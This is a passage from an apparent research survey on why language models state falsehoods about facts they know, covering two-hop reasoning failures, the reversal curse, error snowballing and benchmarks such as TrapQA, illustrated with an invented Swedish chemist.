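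A false statement can also persist without anyone copying it, if it follows a pattern the model can learn. For example, a website might fill every gap in its biographies of Swedish chemists with "Uppsala". The model could learn this pattern from the site's pages about other chemists and apply it to Wennmark, even if the site has no page about her. Removing false statements about Wennmark from the training text would not correct the error, because the model would have learned it from false statements about the others.

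## The view that models fail to combine facts they know

The three explanations so far each concern a single fact that is missing, overridden or contradicted. But a model can also give a false answer when it knows every fact it needs. For example, it may know that Tora Wennmark studied at Lund and when Lund opened, yet say that her university opened in 1477, the year Uppsala opened.

To answer this two-hop question, the model has to get from Wennmark to Lund and then from Lund to 1666. Lund is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts but that the question doesn't name. If the model first writes out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought ("Wennmark studied at Lund, which opened in 1666"), it only has to recall one fact at a time. If it answers at once, it has to find Lund and use it inside the network, which is called latent reasoning.

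Models also need latent reasoning to write ordinary prose. If a chatbot begins a sentence with "The university where Wennmark studied opened in", it has to give the year without first naming the university.

A false answer to a two-hop question shows a failure to combine facts only if the model knows both. Researchers check this by asking the model about each fact separately.

### The compositionality gap

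Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed questions whose parts they could answer separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) confirmed this in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, with tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author. Khandelwal and Pavlick write the first lookup, here from book to author, as $f$ and the second, from author to birth year, as $g$. The gap is the share of examples for which a model gets both $x \to f(x)$ and $f(x) \to g(f(x))$ right, but $x \to g(f(x))$ wrong.

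For example, suppose a model knows both facts needed for 60 of 100 two-hop questions and answers 24 of those 60 correctly. The gap is 36% of all the questions, but the failure rate is 60% among the questions whose facts the model knows, so it matters which figure a study reports.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model combined facts. Many web pages mention both the song "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model can name the spouse of the song's performer without retrieving John Lennon. Researchers can't easily search a commercial model's training text for such shortcuts, so most later studies use invented facts.

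### Facts that work in one direction

A model may also be unable to use a single fact when a question reverses the order in which the training text presented it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, each worded thirty ways, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. The largest model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, which was the order used in training, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

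For other people, the training text gave the name before the description. The model then gave the right description 50% of the time when asked from the name, but never gave the right name when asked from the description. It didn't assign the right name a higher probability than a random one. More data, other model sizes and examples of facts in both orders made no difference. Models could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, however.

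Tests on real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked who her son is. This test is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that even training on trillions of words doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are too rare to appear in both orders.

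The reversal curse complicates the study of two-hop questions. If the training text has only "Wennmark wrote *Salts of the North*", a model may be unable to answer where the author of *Salts of the North* studied, even though it can answer "What did Wennmark write?" Probe questions therefore have to test each fact in the direction the two-hop question uses.

### Facts learned from separate documents

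Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to rule out memorised answers and helpful clues. They made up 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, with the two facts of each pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with both direct and step-by-step answers. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts, and the models had to combine them to answer the two-hop question.

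The models did well on these questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer directly. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, gave the right city practically the same probability as a random one. Since the cities were arbitrary, no more common pattern could have overridden the right answer. This is strong evidence that models can fail to combine facts without overshadowing.

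One possible cause is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order across its layers, since a model has to find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed close to chance. Adding a training signal that rewarded the network for representing the bridge entity didn't help either.

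Llama 3 did answer some two-hop questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. In the first case, the model may simply have learned to associate Russ with Showing. In the second, both facts were available to its attention layers, so the model didn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

Llama 3 could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but it answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. It would have scored roughly 65% if it had combined every pair of facts it knew, so it answered less than a third of the questions it had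 the facts to answer. But it couldn't have reached 20% through shortcuts, so models are capable of some latent reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because the bridge entity plays two roles in training. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns whom Russ married, and to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. This training doesn't require the internal state that produces the name to also start a second lookup. The problem goes away when the model writes the name down, because the output then becomes an input. But this account doesn't explain why it matters whether the second fact is real or invented.

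### Practice in combining facts

Studies from 2026 suggest that a model must be trained to combine the particular facts a question involves. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) extended the 100,000 invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li by giving each person a friend and an enemy. This allowed two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Models with 124 to 774 million parameters recalled single facts with about 97% accuracy in the main comparison but answered only about 1% of the two-hop questions correctly.

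The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine formats. In the best case, accuracy on two-hop questions about these people rose to 76%. For everyone else it stayed at 1% or 2%, although the model still recalled 82% of single facts about them. Text that named the bridge entity ("X's friend is Y, who was born in ...") had no effect on its own. Accuracy rose to 54% with ordinary sentences and 71% with a structured format when the text left out the bridge entity, as the test questions did.

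These gains may partly reflect memorised answers, since the added text was about the same people as the questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at about 1% for the people covered by the added text, which is consistent with that conclusion.

Their design couldn't show which of the two facts needs the practice, because friends and enemies always belonged to the same group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 invented facts, each linking one item to another through a relation. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop examples built from only 95% of those facts. The network learned all of the remaining 2,000 facts but never practised combining them with others.

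| First fact practised | Second fact practised | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network could use an unpractised fact as the first step of a two-hop question, but not as the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the network learns where Hay was born, its lower layers already find the city, and the upper layers only pass it on as output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to find the city, which they have never learned to do for that fact.

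The looped network sends its results through the same layers a second time, so the layers that learned the single fact can also perform the second step. On sentences built from real facts in Wikidata, looped networks scored between 62% and 79% when the second fact was unpractised. The facts were therefore usable, but the ordinary design prevented the network from using them.

This result may also explain the puzzle that Balesni and colleagues left open. When both facts were invented, the model had never been trained to use the second one with the people in the test questions. When the second fact was real, such as who created Scala, the pretraining text probably contained many sentences that combined it with something else. If so, a model should fail when the first fact is real and the second is invented, which their experiments didn't test. It should also do better on Wennmark's question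 than on one whose second fact is obscure, because people often write about Lund's founding year.

The number of training examples that combine facts also matters. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small networks on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". When trained on half of the 40,000 possible two-hop questions, a network answered 99.9% of a sample of the others correctly. Three-hop questions required ten times as many examples, and four-hop questions a hundred times as many, or about two million. Most of this increase came from the number of ways to combine relations, which is 400 for two hops and 160,000 for four. When the researchers fixed the first two relations of the four-hop questions, the amount of data used for two-hop questions was enough.

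All the people in that study appeared in the training questions, so its high scores don't conflict with the failures elsewhere. Nobody knows how many facts receive such practice in natural text. Long documents often mention related facts close together, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether this could replace deliberate practice.

### Losing the ability while keeping the facts

In some controlled experiments on two-hop questions, the network learns to predict only the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every word. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. They built two separate worlds, each with 500 items and 5,000 facts. The training data stated all the facts but contained two-hop sentences only about the first world. They then tested the networks on questions that required combining facts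 about the second.

Three existing designs answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly, whichever way the researchers trained them. One was a looped network, a design that had done well in the study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. The amount of practice may explain the difference, since Zhang and Chen used two or four two-hop sentences for each fact in the first world, while the other study used about seven per practised fact.

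They therefore designed a network called Baton, which also runs the same layers twice. Between the two runs, it converts its prediction of the bridge entity into the form a written word would have as input. This process works much like a chain of thought inside the network. When the most stable version had to predict only the answers, it learned to answer nearly all the questions about the second world and kept doing so.

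When the same version had to predict every word, its accuracy peaked at an average of 78% and then fell to 49%, with individual runs ending between 14% and 86%. At the end, it still answered every probe question about the second world and usually found the bridge entity, but it often failed at the second step. Zhang and Chen traced part of the decline to the other words in the two-hop sentences, but they don't know how training on those words damages the second step.

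This is among the clearest evidence that the ability to combine facts is separate from knowledge of the facts, because the ability declined while the knowledge stayed perfect. But it comes from a single small setting with one sentence template, and no ordinary language model has Baton's design.

### Two steps with the facts in the prompt

Combining facts can be hard even when the model doesn't have to recall them. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. In the simpler of two tests, the prompt gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them. When the prompt contained nothing else, every design scored at least 99%, compared with 20% for guessing.

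The two-hop test gave the birth years of three people and linked three more people to them through statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then had to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3% on average, and almost every model design scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, did better, at about 50%. If they guessed evenly whenever they couldn't work out the answer, they worked it out only about a quarter of the time. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

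This test shows that the difficulty isn't limited to retrieval. It can't show how often a model fails to join stored facts, because it doesn't measure recall from the weights. In the experiments of Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine facts from its prompt, but it had much more training than these models, including training to follow instructions. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models with more training may learn the skill.

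### Four-step questions for commercial models

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models on 967 four-step questions. In one question, the model has to work out who wrote *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), which country he came from (Ireland) and how many three-person committees seven candidates can form (35). Then it has to choose the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, which is Fine Gael. Each question offers four answers, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

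When answering directly, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 55% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 45%. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, all three scored between 71% and 73%. Writing out the steps therefore let them avoid many of the errors they made when answering directly.

Gu and colleagues also asked each step as a separate probe question. When a model had answered all four correctly, its direct answer to the whole question was right only about 60% of the time, averaged over models. Writing out the reasoning raised that figure by 21.9 percentage points. When three of the four steps were wrong, writing out the reasoning made no difference, since the model had too few correct facts to combine.

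The 60% figure isn't a clean measure of the compositionality gap. Every question has a step that requires arithmetic or counting, so some failures may be calculation errors, which would make the figure too low. Lucky guesses raise the figure. A model that guessed evenly without combining the facts would score 25%, so a score of 60% could mean that the models worked out only 47% of the answers. The probe questions were also multiple-choice, so the study may have counted some facts as known when the model had only guessed. GPT-5.4 was right 66% of the time on the last step, and if it guessed whenever it didn't know, about one in six of those correct answers was luck.

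### When one false statement leads to another

Writing out the steps carries its own risk, because the model continues from every statement it has written, including any false ones. In the simplest case, errors just accumulate. If each of ten statements independently has a 95% chance of being true, all ten are true only about 60% of the time. In Omanic, models that answered directly got the last step wrong 28.3% of the time when given the right answers to earlier steps, and 33.0% of the time when they had to rely on their own earlier answers.

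An early mistake can also lead a model to state things it would otherwise reject. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether a US senator from New Hampshire had ever attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. In a new conversation, it correctly said that Hale had gone to Bowdoin.

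The researchers wrote 1,500 yes/no questions, 500 each about senators, prime numbers and connecting flights. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began more than 95% of their answers with "yes" or "no", before any reasoning. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%. When they were wrong, they justified the answer with a false claim. When shown only that claim in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised it as false 67% of the time and GPT-4 87%.

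A tendency to say "no" could explain some of the prime number results. All the numbers were prime, so "no" was the wrong answer to the first question but the right answer to the follow-up question about whether a false factor divides the number. This tendency can't explain the senator and flight results, where the model answered "yes" first and then "no". Only the senator questions depend mainly on stored facts about the world. Both models are now several generations old.

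Answering before reasoning appears to cause much of the problem. When prompted to think step by step, the models made no errors on the senator questions and far fewer on the others. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved a claim that it could recognise as false. A chain of thought lets the model look for the bridge entity before it answers, but a mistake in the chain can cause errors in every later step.

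Sun and colleagues, whose work on text fragments linked the phrase "Lion King" to Elton John, also use fragments to explain snowballing. In their account, an earlier false statement adds fragments that make a related falsehood more likely, so a model that has written "Uppsala" is more likely to write "1477". This connects snowballing with overshadowing, since in both cases an association outweighs a fact that the model can state in a different context.

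Long answers from newer models show the same clustering of errors. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in answers from the Qwen3 family. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, compared with 1.71 times in the model with eight billion parameters. The larger model's errors were more clustered but less frequent. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model.

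Clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. A model may have learned about Wennmark's research but nothing about her childhood, and its errors would then cluster in the paragraph about her childhood. Chakrabarti limited one comparison to answers that contained both kinds of claim, which excludes wholly obscure subjects but not obscure parts of a subject.

In a more direct test, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to score each possible next word, then reduced the probability of words on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. Doing this only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. That supports a causal link between the errors, but the stronger model's scores also contain information about which words are correct, so the method may have corrected some of the later claims directly.

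### Claims assembled from conflicting sources

Contradictory training data could make it much harder to combine facts correctly. Suppose that Wennmark's obituary and the biographical dictionary disagree about her birth year, university, supervisor and employer, and that the obituary is right about all four. A model writes one sentence with all four details. It draws each of them independently, from the obituary with probability 0.7 and from the dictionary with probability 0.3. The chance that the whole sentence matches one of the sources is

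$$0.7^4 + 0.3^4 = 0.2401 + 0.0081 = 0.2482.$$

About 75% of such sentences therefore mix the two sources and describe a person neither source describes. The model gets each detail right 70% of the time, but the full sentence is true only 24% of the time. A reader who checked the details one by one would find a source for each, including the false ones. The mixing depends on sampling, because a model that always gave its most probable answer would take all four details from the obituary.

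Real generation isn't independent, because the model predicts each detail from the text it has already written. Once it has written "Uppsala", the dictionary's other details become more likely, since they appeared beside "Uppsala" in training. Suppose that each later detail has an 80% chance of simply following the source of the first, and that otherwise the model draws it afresh with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Each detail is still right 70% of the time. But the chance of matching one source throughout becomes

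$$0.7 \times 0.94^3 + 0.3 \times 0.86^3 \approx 0.58 + 0.19 = 0.77.$$

The model now writes a fully correct sentence 58% of the time, up from 24%, but it also gets every detail wrong 19% of the time, up from less than 1%. So dependence between the details makes the model's claims more consistent, but when the first detail is wrong, the rest are likely to be wrong too. The training text can also support some details more strongly than others. If other websites copied only the university from the dictionary, a model could combine the dictionary's university with the obituary's other details.

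It is still unclear which of these patterns real models follow. Li and colleagues had suitable training data, because they gave each invented person two complete, contradictory sets of details. But they compared the sets one detail at a time, so their results don't show whether a model would mix them in a single biography. Pham and colleagues used pairs of contradictory biographies that disagreed about only one fact, so their experiment couldn't show this either.

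Tests that combine contradictions with multi-step questions mostly put the contradiction in documents supplied to the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) changes an intermediate fact in a multi-step question the model can already answer, so the supplied fact contradicts the model's memory. *ReCon* (2026) gives the model two versions of the document for the second step, one with the true answer and one with a false answer. In *MAGIC* (2025), two or three statements together contradict another, so a model has to combine them to detect the conflict.

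None of these tests includes both versions of a fact in the training data, so the claim that contradictory training data causes errors in multi-step answers is mostly inferred from separate findings. Contradictions make a model uncertain about single facts, and models have trouble combining even facts they know well. A direct test could give each person in Karmim and colleagues' biographies two conflicting universities, then ask when that person's university opened. If the model split its two-hop answers between the two opening years in the same proportions as its answers about the university, the conflict would have carried over to the second step. If its two-hop answers were no better than chance, the failure to combine facts would have hidden the effect of the contradiction.

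## Is the right answer missing, or does it lose to a stronger association?

If a model answers "Uppsala" when Tora Wennmark actually went to Lund, it may never have learned that fact, or it may have learned it and given the more common answer anyway. To tell which, researchers look at how the model responds to other questions.

Probe questions are the most direct test. If the fact is missing, a model asked whether Wennmark studied at Lund should do no better than when asked the same about an invented chemist. If the fact is stored but a stronger association with Uppsala usually overrides it, the model should answer correctly when the question is worded to favour Uppsala less.

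When a model answers wrongly, the probabilities it gives to other answers can also help show whether it has stored the right one. A model that lacks the fact should divide its probability among universities as it would for an invented Swedish chemist. If it has stored the fact, it should give Lund a higher probability for Wennmark than for the invented chemist, even when Uppsala is still the most probable answer.

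Writing out reasoning before answering can't help a model retrieve a fact that isn't in its weights, though it may help the model infer the fact or make a better guess. If the fact is stored, reasoning might help the model retrieve it, for instance if the model first recalls something else about Wennmark that it associates with Lund.

A stored fact may be hard to retrieve even when no other answer competes with it. Evidence that a model has stored a fact therefore counts against the missing-fact explanation, but doesn't show that a stronger association caused the error.

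### A choice between two scientists

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, combined probe questions with a harder question about the same facts. The main part of their test, TrapQA, has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names and used software to find the pairs whose profiles were most alike. Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both members of a pair, followed by a fact that ruled one out.

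One question describes a theoretical physicist and foreign member of the Royal Society who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein, who won the prize, and Edward Witten. In one version of the test, the model saw only the two names, and in the other it also saw both profiles. In separate conversations, the researchers asked two probe questions, which for this example were whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. The models had no web search.

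Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, both with less reasoning before the answer and with more. All four models predate the autumn 2026 releases. The figures are percentages, and the last three columns refer to the version with names only.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Questions with both probes right | Errors on those questions | Share of all errors made with both probes right |
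|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90 | 0.17 | 76.34 | 18.99 | 60.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22 | 0.00 | 86.26 | 2.62 | 36.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23 | 3.38 | 59.52 | 34.46 | 55.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56 | 0.00 | 79.28 | 6.04 | 45.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50 | 0.00 | 97.13 | 2.01 | 78.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15 | 0.00 | 97.74 | 2.59 | 80.43 |
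| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76 | 0.00 | 85.54 | 7.91 | 57.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26 | 0.00 | 87.04 | 6.25 | 53.00 |

When the prompt gave only the names, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Errors almost disappeared when the prompt also included the profiles. The models could therefore compare two people and understand "never received" when they were given the facts. Between 36% and 80% of the names-only errors came on questions where the model had answered both probes correctly, and at most 5.5% came on questions where it had answered both incorrectly.

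The 80% figure is for Gemini, which rarely failed a probe, so almost any error it made would be on a question where it got both probes right. The error rate on those questions is more informative, and it ranged from about 2% for Gemini to 34% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Knowing the facts still made a large difference. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the wrong scientist 6% of the time when it got both probes right and 37% of the time when it didn't.

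### What the correct probe answers establish

A model can get a yes/no probe right by luck. In TrapQA the two probes always have opposite answers, so a model that says yes to everything gets exactly one right. If a model knows one of the two facts and guesses the other at random, it will get both probes right on half of these questions and one right on the other half. It should choose the wrong scientist about as often in each half, because the random guess doesn't affect the main question.

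GPT-5.2 with more reasoning made 159 errors with both probes right and 133 with one right. If all 133 came from questions on which it knew one fact and guessed the other, a similar number of the 159 came from lucky guesses on such questions. For Claude with more reasoning (66 errors with both right and 107 with one) and DeepSeek with reasoning (140 and 152), lucky guesses could account for every error with both probes right. For Gemini with more reasoning, they could account for only about 18 of 74.

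This estimate is pessimistic, since a model may fail a probe because it has learned something false rather than because it is guessing. But by this estimate, Gemini's few errors are better evidence than the much larger numbers of errors from other models. Gemini also wrote the questions, which may have affected its results, and Hu and colleagues advise caution in comparing it with the others. Asking each probe several times in different words would have reduced the uncertainty.

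Even a model that firmly knows both facts may fail because it can't combine them. The main question requires retrieving and comparing facts about two people, whereas each probe concerns one person. Balesni and colleagues found a similar contrast in two-hop questions, where Llama 3 could combine facts from its prompt but not two invented facts stored in its weights. TrapQA therefore shows that models at least sometimes fail to use facts they can state, but it doesn't show that a stronger association displaced those facts.

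Some results do suggest a misleading association. All eight combinations of model and reasoning setting got the same ten questions wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The models may share an association that favours the wrong scientist, although unusually hard or faulty questions would have the same effect. When a model got only one probe right, it was also more likely to choose wrongly if it had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist than if it had missed the fact about the right one. The difference was between 2 and 32 percentage points across the eight combinations, as one would expect if a model favours the wrong scientist until a fact rules them out.

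A smaller set of questions about athletes, musicians and buildings gives further evidence that errors depend on more than whether the model knows the facts. GPT-5.2 answered both probes correctly for 85% of the questions in each group, but it chose wrongly on 7.2% of the questions about athletes, 9.6% about musicians and 17.4% about buildings.

TrapQA's other part has 500 questions about everyday decisions. A typical one is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. A natural explanation is the familiar association between short distances and walking, since the questions don't require rare facts. For that reason, they also provide little evidence about why a model misstates a rare fact it has learned.

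### The theory behind TrapQA

Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between "keys" and "tasks". A key is a feature of the prompt, such as a scientist's name or a striking phrase. A task is what the model does in response, such as retrieving that person's awards. The model's probability for an answer $y$ to a prompt $z$ is a weighted average over combinations of the two:

$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\,P(y \mid z;k,t).$$

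Each combination also has a weight $\pi(k,t)$, which reflects how often the key and task appeared together in training. The theory compares the correct combination, which leads to the right answer, with a "shortcut", which leads to the wrong one. Let $F$ be the shortcut's weight divided by the weight of the correct combination. Let $R$ be the probability that the shortcut produces the wrong answer, divided by the probability that the correct combination produces the right one. Under the theory's assumptions,

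$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim F \times R \ge 1.$$

A shortcut is by definition the more frequent combination, so $F$ is greater than one. The researchers assume that $R$ is at least one, meaning that the shortcut leads to its answer at least as reliably as the correct combination leads to its own. Under this assumption, the wrong answer is at least as probable as the right one.

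The most important assumption is that the prompt doesn't change the odds between the two candidates. Normally, the odds after reading a description are the earlier odds multiplied by how much better the description fits one candidate than the other. If training favours Einstein over Witten by 20 to 1, but the words "never received the Nobel Prize" favour Witten by 100 to 1, Witten should win by 5 to 1. The assumption replaces the 100 with 1, so Einstein wins by 20 to 1 regardless of the description.

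The theorem adds little to its assumption that the description has no influence, since it follows almost immediately that the more frequent association wins. TrapQA's results show that this assumption usually fails. If it held, models would choose the same scientist whether or not the description said that the person had won the prize, and they would be right only when that scientist happened to be the correct one. Yet most of the models were right about 90% of the time or more.

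Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption doesn't always hold. They expect it to apply to pairs who rarely appear together in the training text, because a model that has often read about two people together may have learned to tell them apart. Errors should therefore be rarer for pairs who share many documents, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no counts from the models' training data.

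They also give a less restrictive version, in which the prompt can raise or lower each combination's weight by up to a factor of $B$. The shortcuts still win if their total frequency advantage exceeds $B^2$, which is 100 to 1 when $B$ is 10. This version is more plausible, but nobody has measured $B$, so it can't predict which questions a model will get wrong.

### Popular answers and famous candidates

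If frequent associations cause errors, wrong answers might tend to be more popular than right ones. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi et al., 2025) tested this by asking six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. It measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that covered a person or place.

In the results for ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one. Between 20% and 40% appeared in the same Wikipedia documents as the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. For example, a film's producer may appear alongside the film more often than its director does, and the model may name the producer when asked for the director.

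If wrong answers came at random from the same pool as right ones, about half of them would be more popular than the right one, so the lower end of the first range isn't evidence of a preference for popular answers. The medians also differ by subject.

| ChatGPT's wrong answers | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of the right answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the answer given | 5 | 39 | 186 |
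| Distinct answers as a share of all wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

For films, the typical wrong answer was a more obscure person than the real director. The preference for popular answers was clear only for players' birthplaces, where the model repeatedly named the same cities and was least accurate. That fits the missing-fact view, because a large city is a sensible guess for a player whose birthplace the model never learned. Ni and colleagues also conclude that the preference is stronger where models have less knowledge.

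In TrapQA, fame had the opposite effect. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by their Wikipedia page's length, views and external links. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, but all eight combinations of model and setting made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Claude with less reasoning erred 17.4% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% otherwise. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the figures were 8.2% and 13.5%.

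The two results are compatible because the tasks are different. In an open question, the model has to produce a name from thousands of possibilities, and it is more likely to produce a popular one when it can't retrieve the right one. TrapQA supplies both names, so the model doesn't have to recall an obscure scientist. Its answer depends on whether it can rule out the other candidate, and it probably knows more about a famous one. Excluding Einstein because he won the Nobel Prize is easier than excluding a little-known chemist because of an award that few pages mention.

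A misleading association may therefore involve a particular relation rather than a person's general fame. Einstein's name is closely tied to special relativity, so a model may choose him even when asked about a physicist who did *not* formulate that theory. His fame wouldn't have the same effect in a question about who won a chess tournament. Similarly, "Uppsala" is a strong competing answer for Wennmark's university because it often follows "Swedish chemist" and "studied at", not because the city is well known.

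Hu and colleagues favour this interpretation after ruling out general fame, but they didn't measure how often each name appears with each relation. Their fame result doesn't contradict the overshadowing law, which concerns statements with shared wording, not how often a name appears overall.

### Stored facts and retrievable facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether errors come from missing facts or from failures to retrieve them. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the article's order, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at a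 particular club.

The model received every prompt eight times. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's answers were right on at least one of the two storage tasks. It counted as known only if more than half were right on each of the four questions.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they couldn't reliably recall 26% to 34% of them. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of articles and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed fifth.

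The two scoring rules account for part of the gap. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each storage or retrieval task, and the results were independent. It would pass at least one of two storage tasks 99% of the time but all four retrieval questions only 66% of the time. Results for the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller. A gap also appeared on questions in the article's own order, where GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

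The passage may also help a model work out a fact it never learned. If an article says that Wennmark grew up in Malmö, which is close to Lund, a model that knows nothing about her education might still continue with "Lund". Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. They also note that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, so their results don't show how well a model retains a fact that appeared once in an obituary. The high storage figures are therefore compatible with the singleton bound, which concerns facts that the training text may not contain.

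Reversed questions give clearer evidence that models can recognise answers they can't produce. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did noticeably worse when they could choose from a list, and nine did better. Berglund and colleagues had found no sign of the right name in the model's probabilities when they reversed invented facts. The results may differ because facts on Wikipedia also appear elsewhere on the web, sometimes in the opposite order, whereas Berglund and colleagues controlled the order in which each fact was stated.

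Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, used a simpler test. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again, varying the wording, the instructions and the amount of randomness. With ten paraphrases, at least one attempt gave the right answer in about 62% of cases. The facts aren't necessarily missing in the other cases, because further paraphrases might have worked.

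Some recoveries were probably lucky guesses. Gemma answered the typical recoverable question correctly on only 17% of 30 paraphrases, and Llama on 13%. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases gave almost no extra hint of the answer, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses.

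Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that never reaches the output. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models and trained a classifier on the models' internal activations to recognise right answers. They measured how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. The classifier outperformed scores based on the models' output probabilities by a relative average of 40%, with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. The researchers had to supply the right answer in those cases, so this too is evidence of recognition.

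Recognition tests can also be too easy. In *Memory vs. Context?*, small models that almost never produced some facts still ranked the right answer above a random alternative at least half of the time. Guessing between two options would also be right half of the time, so only scores well above that suggest stored knowledge.

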